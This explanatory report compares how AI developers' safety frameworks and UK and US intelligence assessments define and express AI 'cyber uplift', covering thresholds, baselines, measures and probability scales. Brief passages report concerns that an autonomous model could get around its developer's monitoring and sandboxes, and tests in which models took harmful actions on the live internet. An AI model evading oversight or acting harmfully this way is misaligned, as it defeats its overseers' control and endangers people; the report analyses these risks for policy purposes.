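# The inconsistent vocabulary of AI cyber uplift in developer frameworks and government assessments

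## What a claim about cyber uplift has to say

Cyber uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve against computer systems with access to an AI system than without it. AI companies and governments now publish judgements about it in terms that do not match. Microsoft rates a model "High" if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a low-to-medium skilled attacker trying to mount highly disruptive attacks. This wording, current in January 2026, appears in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI will "highly likely" enhance the techniques skilled attackers use to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Microsoft's wording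 describes how much a model helps without giving a probability, whereas the NCSC gives a probability but does not say how much better those attackers will become.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to get into a system, and an exploit is the code that uses it. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists when attackers use it. Once the vendor issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known (or "n-day") vulnerability, and attackers have to look for systems without the update. So a model that only speeds up attacks on known flaws mainly endangers people who update late, while a model that finds zero-days also endangers people who have installed every fix.

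### Who writes these claims, and for whom

Developers define capability levels in frontier AI frameworks, the published documents in which they specify which capabilities they treat as dangerous in their most advanced models and what they will do when a model has them. The most immediate users of a framework are the developer's own staff, who must decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. A level such as Microsoft's "High" is therefore a condition for actions the company has set out in advance, not a prediction that anyone will carry out an attack.

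Government test bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test models on tasks and publish the results, which measure the performance of particular models under test conditions. Some express the result as a task horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Officials use these results to track what the newest models can do, and defenders use them too. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presented joint work with the NCSC on defensive uses of AI, following AISI research in which AI agents made rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios.

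Intelligence assessment bodies, such as the NCSC's assessment team, make forecasts. The team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Its judgements inform government policy and are also written for large companies, public bodies and sole traders. It uses a probability yardstick, an official table that ties terms such as "highly likely" to ranges of probability. In its 2026 annual report, the NCSC called it "highly likely" that criminals or others would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK before 2028, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. That forecast covers every AI system and every attacker, whereas a framework or a test usually concerns one model.

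Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and the practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies had promised at the summit to publish frameworks before the next one in France. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the pledge and twelve developers had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

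The signatories also promised to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a severe risk as intolerable. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, as reproduced by AGORA (2024), lets a company define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment context or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Some of the present variety in terms results from this freedom, though the two earliest authors had already chosen their own.

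### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts thresholds into four types. One type, the compute threshold, is an amount of computation used in training. Anyone with the training records can check it, and more computation has so far tended to bring more capability. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a large model may be harmless, so the Forum recommends compute only as a first filter. For cyber risk, it suggests that developers then compare the model with a reference model.

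A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, triggers further testing or safeguards. Most cyber thresholds are of this kind. Developers can test an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the harm also depends on how people use the system after release, which a capability test may miss.

A developer using an outcome threshold describes a real-world harm, such as the theft of a company's critical data from a well-protected network, and acts if a model would help cause it. Meta is the main example. This approach connects the model to actual damage, but the scenarios are hard to write because they must be complete enough to cover the danger and realistic enough to test.

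A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. It comes closest to what society cares about, but it is the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history, and they face adversaries who adapt. Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and the Forum thinks that decision needs discussion well beyond the companies. Developers have made little progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and criticised the use of words such as "severe" without measurable criteria. The method of measurement is unsettled even for the other kinds of threshold, and AISI and the OECD's AI unit put it first among their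 open questions in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

A compute threshold does not refer to attackers. Capability and outcome thresholds can be uplift claims if they specify who the model helps. A risk threshold depends on several inputs, including uplift, the number of people who would attempt an attack, and the damage each successful attack would do.

### The six elements of an uplift claim

A complete uplift claim specifies the actor, the task, the target, the baseline, the amount of help, and how sure the author is. The baseline is the tools and information the author assumes the attacker has without the AI system. The two statements from the opening specify different items on this list.

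| Element | Microsoft's "High" level | NCSC judgement on zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Low-to-medium skilled | Skilled, and able to adapt or build AI models |
| Task | Creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Finding and exploiting zero-days |
| Target | Open-ended, including critical infrastructure | Not stated |
| Baseline | Tools and information now available, including downloadable AI models | Not stated |
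| Amount of help | "Meaningful" | "Enhance", with no size |
| How sure | Not stated | "Highly likely" |

A claim about cyber uplift has to name both the attacker and the task, because help with one part of an attack doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, predicted that novices would get "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and other deception, but none in lateral movement, where an intruder spreads from one machine to others on the same network. Developers' thresholds tend to focus on unskilled attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally leave out the highly skilled, well-resourced groups that may be able to do the most harm.

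The target also matters because an unpatched home router and a bank's payment system require different attacks. Several developers specify a hardened target, meaning a system protected by current good security practice. But the Forum finds limited agreement on what counts as good practice, so two companies that both write "hardened" may mean different systems.

The baseline is the element most likely to change a result unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to set it. A developer can fix the baseline at a date, as Anthropic did with 2023 when assessing risk before safeguards, or count only the marginal risk, which is what the new model adds to everything already available. Meta measured marginal risk and included other companies' frontier models in the comparison. Amazon compared against public research and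 existing tools such as internet search.

In a hypothetical example, five models come out in succession, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points over the best model before it. A company that acts only at 10 points of marginal uplift would not act on any of them, even though the fifth model is 20 points above the baseline set at the fixed starting date. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also sees drawbacks in using a fixed date, because the threat changes for reasons unrelated to AI and a developer that keeps an old standard may fall behind rivals that do not.

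Most authors describe the amount of help with an adjective. The Forum concedes that developers must use judgement to apply "significant", "meaningful" and "material", and that these terms make companies harder to compare. Magic, a developer of AI coding models, instead gives a number. METR records that one part of Magic's cyber threshold is at least a tenfold fall in the cost to a malicious expert of discovering zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure.

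Statements of certainty cover two separate things, the likelihood of the event and analytic confidence, which is the quality of the evidence behind the judgement. A threshold needs neither because it is only a condition, but both matter when a developer announces that a model has or has not reached it. The Forum admits that the field does not yet know which combination of evidence is enough for such an announcement.

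### Difference and ratio

An author who replaces the adjective with a number still has to choose how to define uplift. If p₀ is an attacker's chance of success without the AI system and p₁ is the chance with it, for the same task and target, uplift can be the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker | Without AI (p₀) | With AI (p₁) | Difference | Ratio |
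|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 |
| Skilled | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.33 |

The skilled attackers gain twice as much as the novices if uplift is measured as the difference in success rates, but the novices gain far more if it is measured as a ratio, since their chances triple while those of the skilled attackers rise by a third. Both calculations are correct. Part of the gap comes from the starting points, because an attacker who already succeeds 60% of the time cannot reach a ratio above 1.67, however good the model, while a novice who succeeds 5% of the time could in principle reach 20. The NCSC's qualifier "from low base" matters for this reason, although its four-step scale of uplift does not specify which measure its analysts had in mind. The ratio is undefined for an attacker who had no chance without AI, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

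The difference in the chance of success is the more useful measure for estimating harm, because it can be multiplied by the number of attempts. If 1,000 novices and 100 skilled attackers each try once, AI adds 100 successful attacks by novices and 20 by skilled attackers, even though each skilled attacker gained more. AI may also lead to more attempts by making them quicker or cheaper. If the novices now try 2,000 times, their successes rise from 50 to 300, an increase of 250. The 10-point rise in the chance per attempt would have added only 100 if the number of attempts had stayed the same. A full account of how much AI helps would therefore cover time and cost as well as the chance of success.

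Researchers can estimate p₀ and p₁ with a controlled trial, often called an uplift study. They give one group the AI system and another group ordinary resources such as a search engine, set both the same task, and compare the results. Most other common tests have the model work alone on hacking puzzles or simulated networks. These tests show what the model can do, but they don't measure p₀, so estimating uplift from them requires an assumption about how well people do without the model.

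Trials can also be too small to give a reliable estimate. With 20 novices in each group, success rates of 5% and 15% mean one success in one group and three in the other. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so an author who reported only "a threefold uplift" would be leaving out how uncertain the estimate is.

A claim of more uplift has to name its measure, because the choice of measure can also decide whether a developer acts. If a company sets its threshold at a doubling of the attacker's chances, the model in the table crosses it for novices but not for skilled attackers. If the threshold is an increase of 15 percentage points, the reverse is true.

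## How AI developers define dangerous cyber capability

None of the six developers in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison gives a number, whether a difference or a ratio, for the amount of help that would make a model dangerous. They also differ in which other elements of an uplift claim they specify. The table below breaks down their cyber thresholds by element, using the wording current in January 2026. "Blank" means the threshold's own wording leaves the element out. The table has no column for how sure the developer has to be because none of the thresholds specifies it.

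| Developer and level | Actor | Task | Target | Baseline | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Blank | Public research and tools | "Material" |
| Anthropic (removed February 2026) | Blank | Sophisticated destructive attacks | Blank | Blank | "Significantly enhance or automate" |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Blank | High-impact attacks | Blank | Blank | "Sufficient" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
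| Meta, Cyber 1 | Blank | Breaking into a network from start to finish | Company-sized network with best-practice protection | Blank | Automation |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Blank | Finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days | Popular, well-secured software | Blank | Automation that outpaces defenders |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Blank | Long-form fraud and scams at scale | Individuals or companies | Blank | Enough for widespread economic damage |
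| Microsoft, High | Low-to-medium skilled | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Open-ended, including critical infrastructure | Blank | "Meaningful" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Exploiting major vulnerabilities (low-skilled), or novel strategies (expert) | Hardened targets (expert only) | Blank | "Meaningful" (low-skilled), "enables" (expert) |
| OpenAI, High | Blank | Running whole operations, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened" (whole operations only) | Blank | Automation that removes bottlenecks |
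| OpenAI, Critical | Blank | Developing zero-day exploits of every severity, or running novel attacks from start to finish | Hardened systems | Blank | No human intervention, or only a high-level goal |

Microsoft and Meta do specify a baseline elsewhere, but only Amazon writes one into the threshold itself.

The Forum listed only thresholds on which it saw agreement among its members, so their frameworks may contain others. It also left out non-member companies such as xAI, which develops the Grok models. OpenAI's entries match version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework.

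### Help to an attacker of stated skill

Amazon's threshold comes closest to a complete uplift claim. It specifies a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, which makes it nearly detailed enough to test in a controlled trial. Researchers could recruit people at that level, give half the model and the other half public tools, and count how many in each group find a new, high-value vulnerability. They would still have to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as "material".

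Amazon's baseline rises as downloadable models improve, which exposes the threshold to risk creep. A model with the same abilities could cross the threshold one year and fall short of it the next.

Amazon's threshold also requires the model to help with new vulnerabilities. A model that could run a whole attack using only known vulnerabilities would not meet it, but could reach OpenAI's High level, which accepts the automation of whole operations as an alternative to finding vulnerabilities. Two companies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model is dangerous from the same test results.

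Microsoft defines four levels of cyber capability. A model rated Low can gather public information about security threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. A model rated Medium helps a low-skilled attacker with phishing and similar deception by automating parts of the preparation, such as choosing targets, but not the execution. Microsoft uses the phrase "meaningful uplift" for both High and Critical, but the levels differ in the attacker and the task.

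The boundary between High and Critical is hard to apply because the same model could fit both descriptions. A model reaches Critical if it gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in identifying and exploiting major vulnerabilities. But the "low-to-medium skilled" attackers at High already include the low-skilled, and one of Microsoft's examples for High is the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits, which looks at least as difficult as exploiting a major vulnerability. The order would make sense if "meaningful" meant more help at Critical than at High, since a person with very little skill needs far more help to exploit a major vulnerability than a person with some training does. However, nothing in the wording confirms this interpretation.

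A model also reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute new and effective strategies against hardened targets. This is an exception to the Forum's observation that developers generally leave highly skilled groups out of their thresholds. The Forum's explanation for leaving them out is that they may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms.

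Four of the six companies do not specify the attacker, so their definitions can include experts as well as novices. The tester has to choose which attacker to consider, and that choice can decide the result. In the invented figures used earlier, a model tripled novices' chances of success but raised those of skilled attackers by only a third. A tester might well call that effect "significant" if they had novices in mind, but might not if they had a foreign intelligence service in mind.

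### Expected harm at Google and outcomes at Meta

A model reaches Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" when it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If N is the number of attempted attacks, p the chance that each one succeeds, and D the average damage of a successful attack, then expected harm is N × p × D. The additional expected harm is N₁p₁D₁ − N₀p₀D₀, where the subscript 1 marks values with the model and 0 marks values without it.

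Very different threats can produce the same total expected harm. Suppose 10,000 petty criminals each attempt one attack, the model raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and each success does $1 million of damage. On average, the model then adds 100 successful attacks and $100 million of harm. Now suppose a single expert group attempts one attack on a power company, the model raises its chance of success from 10% to 30%, and success would do $500 million of damage. That also adds $100 million of expected harm. The Forum regards it as an open question for the whole field how to define uplift that may come from many novices together or from one actor who becomes able to mount a very large attack.

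Google's wording covers both cases, which is an advantage over a threshold that describes only one kind of attacker. The drawback is that tests on the model can provide evidence only about p, so someone has to estimate N and D from other sources. The Forum classes the level as a capability threshold, but in practice it works much more like a risk threshold. "Sufficient" also differs in meaning from "meaningful" or "material". It means whatever amount of help is needed to produce harm at severe scale, so the uncertainty is in what counts as "severe".

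Meta defines dangerous cyber capability in terms of events. Its Cyber 1 outcome is the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practices such as full patching and multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password. No other developer in the table describes a target so concretely. A tester could build a network that fits this description and see whether a model breaks into it.

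A model reaches Cyber 2 if it finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". This depends partly on how fast defenders work, so testing the model alone can't establish whether it is in Cyber 2. A model could drop out of Cyber 2 without getting any worse if software companies used AI to find and fix flaws within hours, and an old model could enter it if they slowed down.

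One of Meta's cyber thresholds, Cyber 3, covers widespread economic damage through fraud and scams. Fraud doesn't always require breaking into a computer, so a model could reach this threshold by being good at deceiving people. A model could not cross Amazon's or OpenAI's cyber threshold through skill at deception alone.

### Automation at OpenAI

OpenAI defines its High and Critical cyber thresholds without the word "uplift". A model reaches High when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI gives two ways of doing this: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical when, with suitable tools, it can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or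 devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones, but neither specifies which defences a target must have to qualify. The distinction matters because the two levels have very different consequences. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model externally. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for that level.

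Unlike an uplift threshold, an automation threshold describes what the model can do regardless of who is using it, but the two are related. If a model can carry out an attack by itself with a 50% chance of success, and anyone can start it with a single instruction, a novice who would have succeeded 5% of the time now succeeds 50% of the time, an uplift of 45 percentage points. A skilled attacker who already succeeded 60% of the time gains nothing on a single attempt. More generally, if the model's success rate is q and the attacker's own is p₀, the attacker gains q − p₀ by handing over the attack when q is larger, and nothing otherwise.

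Even skilled attackers may be able to carry out more attacks with AI. The Forum points out that human attacks are limited by the operators' expertise and availability, while an autonomous system could attack many targets at once and without pause. OpenAI's phrase about bottlenecks to scaling seems to refer to this effect, and the company describes the risk as an increase in the volume of existing kinds of attack, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

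Automation is also easier to test than uplift because the test requires no human participants or control group. But the result is not directly comparable to a finding of "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person.

OpenAI is also concerned about automation because a model with High cyber capability that can work for long periods without direction could get around the company's own technical controls, such as monitoring and the isolated environments in which it runs models. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, before it uses a High model internally on a large scale. The concept of uplift does not cover this danger, because uplift means help given to an attacker and a misaligned model could cause this harm without one.

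OpenAI's thresholds for other risks include elements that its cyber thresholds lack. For biological and chemical weapons, its framework defines High as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and sets the baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For AI research, it compares the model's effect with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

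OpenAI does use a dated baseline earlier, when it decides which categories of risk to track. It tracks a category only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale, at the same cost, or with the same kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those available as of 2021. Cybersecurity passed that test, but OpenAI's thresholds for it refer only to "existing" bottlenecks, with no date. This may be deliberate, since a threshold that describes an absolute ability needs a baseline less than one that describes an improvement.

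### Two frameworks at OpenAI

OpenAI also has a second set of levels for cyber capability, Tiers 1 to 3, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

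| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from one incident |
| Models covered | Chosen by OpenAI, without a legal compute threshold | Those that fall under the California and EU definitions |
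| What follows from a high level | Safeguards before release at High, and a halt to development at Critical | No release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |

OpenAI's governance framework counts $1 billion of economic damage as severe, while its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at hundreds of billions. The two frameworks describe nearly the same capabilities, although one might expect the governance framework's levels to be lower because a less capable model could cause $1 billion of damage. Its Tier 3 repeats the text of the Preparedness Framework's Critical level almost word for word, and its Tier 2 contains all of High. A reader therefore cannot tell from the description of a capability level how much harm OpenAI associates with it.

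The one addition in Tier 2 is that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the bottlenecks that High describes. High does not specify who is helped or by how much. A model reaches High under the Preparedness Framework if it removes the bottlenecks, whereas Tier 2 of the governance framework also requires that removing them substantially helps small organisations.

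A model might be able to run a complete attack on a reasonably hardened network but need so much computing power that only a government or a very large criminal group could afford it. That model would meet OpenAI's definition of High but not clearly its definition of Tier 2, because small organisations would get little from it. OpenAI may not have intended any difference, and it does not define "small organisation". By contrast, its Tier 2 threshold for biology keeps the wording of the High threshold, including the references to a novice and the 2021 baseline.

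OpenAI also lists examples for each tier, and those for Tier 2 go beyond anything in High. They include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in technically novel ways, running long stealthy campaigns or short aggressive ones, and consistently increasing damage or avoiding discovery. Tier 2 is harder to reach than High if OpenAI's staff treat these examples as requirements, but the two levels are roughly equivalent if staff treat them as illustrations.

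Tier 1 has no counterpart in the Preparedness Framework, where High is the lowest level. The tier is broader than its name suggests. It includes both models that offer nothing beyond public resources and models that may give "material technical assistance" to active cyber operations using known methods. One example is a coordinated campaign that affects several organisations. Amazon uses "material" for the amount of uplift that triggers action, at least for help with new vulnerabilities, whereas OpenAI uses it for the bottom tier.

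### Two frameworks at Anthropic

Anthropic's entry in the Forum's table needs a correction. The wording comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where it describes a capability to investigate rather than a formal capability threshold. The policy set such thresholds, each with required safeguards, for two areas: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and autonomous AI research. It listed cyber operations separately, among capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present".

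Anthropic had to apply a specified standard of protection to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. For a model that could significantly enhance destructive cyber attacks, the company had promised only to consult experts, run tests before or after release, document notable results, and consider restricting access, however great the model's cyber capability.

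Anthropic treated weapons and cyber operations differently, explaining that it saw no clear reason to expect defences against weapons to improve enough to offset the danger. For cyber operations, it thought a stricter standard might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar capabilities. This argument concerns the balance between attack and defence rather than the amount of uplift. On this view, a model might give attackers a great deal of uplift and still not need a stricter standard.

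The Forum published its comparison on 13 February 2026. Its entry on Anthropic went out of date eleven days later, when version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The new version has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyber attacks: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, and automated research in important fields. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company removed its references to cyber operations without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may now think cyber attacks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

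That suggestion is plausible because the policy defines catastrophe so narrowly. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and addresses narrower legal definitions in separate documents. An attack that cost several billion dollars could count as catastrophic under California law and still fall well below this level. Later revisions did not restore a cyber threshold. Anthropic's version history (2026) mentions none among the changes in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, the last of which dates from May 2026.

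Anthropic's other framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover cyber offence, along with weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported its publication in December 2025, shortly before the California law took effect. Anthropic says the framework has a "tiered system" for evaluating what its models can do in each area. The scaling policy remains the company's voluntary statement of best practice. Anthropic already had cyber tiers when the Forum compiled its table, but the Forum quoted the scaling policy, which had none.

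OpenAI covers cyber capability in both its voluntary and its legal framework, under different names, while Anthropic covers it only in its legal framework. Anthropic has behaved as though cyber attacks are a severe risk, but someone who compared the two companies' voluntary documents in 2026 would conclude that only OpenAI regards them as one.

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August under its scaling policy. According to an independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report has no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber capability, yet that subject accounts for more of the changes than any other. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", primarily because of tests by UK AISI in which models took harmful actions on the live internet, so evidence about hacking appears under misalignment. It had also held Mythos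 5 back from general release because of the model's offensive cyber abilities, for which the policy sets no limit.

The same commentary records another use of "uplift", for gains made by a model rather than an attacker. Anthropic tries to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the output of Anthropic's models. It counts an attempt as successful only if it involves many transcripts and produces uplift, meaning that the model trained on them gets better at tests in areas such as coding, biology and cyber offence. Anthropic has also proposed a separate scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, on the grounds that developers and governments have no consistent terms for them.

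### When a developer treats a level as reached

The thresholds do not specify how much evidence a developer needs before it acts, but some companies have rules for this. Under its governance framework, OpenAI runs inexpensive tests before release and decides in advance which scores would indicate a possible new tier. A low score can help rule out a tier, because a model that cannot solve simple hacking exercises is very unlikely to break into a hardened network. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the tier, because it may solve the exercises and still fail on the network. OpenAI therefore follows a high score with expert testers and more expensive evaluations.

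OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also regards the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and prompts may bring out more ability later. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company would similarly act as though a model had passed a formal threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

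Google DeepMind uses the term "alert threshold" for a related idea. The threshold is a score on its early-warning evaluations, set below the capability level to leave time to prepare. When a model reaches the alert threshold for cyber uplift, Google thinks the model may be close to level 1 but has not concluded that it provides the uplift described in that level.

Under these rules, similar announcements can rest on different findings. "The model has reached High" may mean that OpenAI measured the capability, or that it could not rule the capability out and applied the label as a precaution. "The model has reached the alert threshold" means that a test score was high enough to justify preparing for a capability forecast to come later. These findings are therefore not points on a single scale.

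To gather stronger evidence, the Forum proposes a "bottleneck assessment", in which testers examine whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at the tasks that usually hold attackers back. The tasks it lists include planning an attack, discovering a new zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. This assessment compares the model with a baseline even where the threshold has none, although what counts as "significantly" better is still a matter of judgement.

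Developers also have an interest in how they make that judgement. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Anthropic was discussing its own earlier thresholds, but the point applies to any company that decides for itself whether its model's help is "meaningful", "material" or "sufficient".

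## How intelligence agencies describe AI's help to attackers

Developers' cyber thresholds do not specify how sure the company must be that a threshold has been met. British and American intelligence analysts have official rules for expressing certainty, including a probability yardstick in each country. Neither yardstick covers how much AI helps attackers. The NCSC described the amount of help in both 2024 and 2025, but used a ranked table only in 2024.

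### The British and American scales

Defence Intelligence, which serves the UK's Ministry of Defence and armed forces, developed the first common British yardstick in the early 2000s. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) is responsible for the updated version that analysts across the UK government now use. PHIA, a post with a supporting team inside the Joint Intelligence Organisation, leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts.

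The British ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American ones come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which applies to all US intelligence agencies.

| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
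| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | About 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

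The British scale has six gaps of about five percentage points each, so roughly 30 points of the probability range have no term. An analyst who thinks an event has a 77% chance must round down to "likely" or up to "highly likely". Defence Intelligence (2023) explained that the scale has gaps to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The UK government prefers words to figures for a similar reason. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence allows.

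The American ranges have no gaps, but neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so an 80% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Each range also has two terms. The directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms, and analysts who mix them must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The two countries differ most on "unlikely", which covers about 10 percentage points in the UK and 25 in the US. If analysts in both countries put the chance of an attack at 42%, the British would call it a "realistic possibility" and the Americans would call it "unlikely". A minister who read both reports could reasonably think the agencies disagreed. At 50%, the Americans would write "roughly even chance" and the British would have no term.

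The scales are closer in the upper half. "Likely" begins at 55% in both, and the British "highly likely" fits inside the American "very likely". A British "highly likely" can therefore become "very likely" in an American report without misleading anyone. Translating an American "very likely" as "highly likely" is less safe, because it might mean 93%, for which the British scale has no term.

All of this depends on readers consulting the scale, because people interpret probability words quite differently without it. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that reform of the US agencies is a chance to rethink how analysts express probability.

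### Likelihood and confidence

Two forecasts can have the same probability and deserve very different amounts of trust. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nobody expects to revise that figure. An analyst might also estimate a 50% chance that a criminal group has its own AI model for writing malware, based on one unconfirmed report. A second report could move that estimate to 10% or 90%.

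British analysts rate their analytic confidence as High, Moderate or Low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Volatility probably matters a great deal for AI, because good sources on what attackers did last year may be a poor guide to what they can do with next year's models.

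US intelligence analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule prevents sentences such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", in which a hurried reader may take "high" as a description of the danger. Some earlier US estimates used confidence language without explaining it, including the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, according to NIU (2024), a research paper from the National Intelligence University. Congress responded to the Iraq estimate and the 9/11 attacks with a 2004 law on analytic standards, and a 2007 directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain it.

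Neither of the NCSC's published assessments of AI (2024 and 2025) contains a confidence rating. The 2025 assessment comes closest, with a general warning that AI is changing fast and "technical surprise is likely". On the probability yardstick, "likely" means a 55–75% chance, but the NCSC does not specify which of its judgements a surprise would change. Readers also can't tell whether a particular forecast is based on classified reports of attackers' activity or on general reasoning about what AI models can do.

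The word "high" has three technical meanings in this field. It refers to probability in "highly likely", to the quality of the evidence in "High confidence", and to what a model can do in OpenAI's "High capability".

### The 2024 table of uplift

In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC forecast how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the following two years. The first group is highly capable states. The second includes other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised crime groups. The third includes less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who attack for political causes. The NCSC made a separate forecast for each stage of an attack, from reconnaissance (researching the target) to exfiltration (taking the data out).

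| Attackers | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Capable states, companies and organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Less-skilled attackers | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

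A key under the table ranks the amounts, from smallest to largest, as minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. A reader who missed the key would probably take plain "uplift" as a general term that includes the others, and might conclude that states' "moderate uplift" in reconnaissance was at least as large as less-skilled attackers' "uplift", when the NCSC ranked it lower. Six of the fifteen entries are plain "uplift", so the misreading could affect much of the table.

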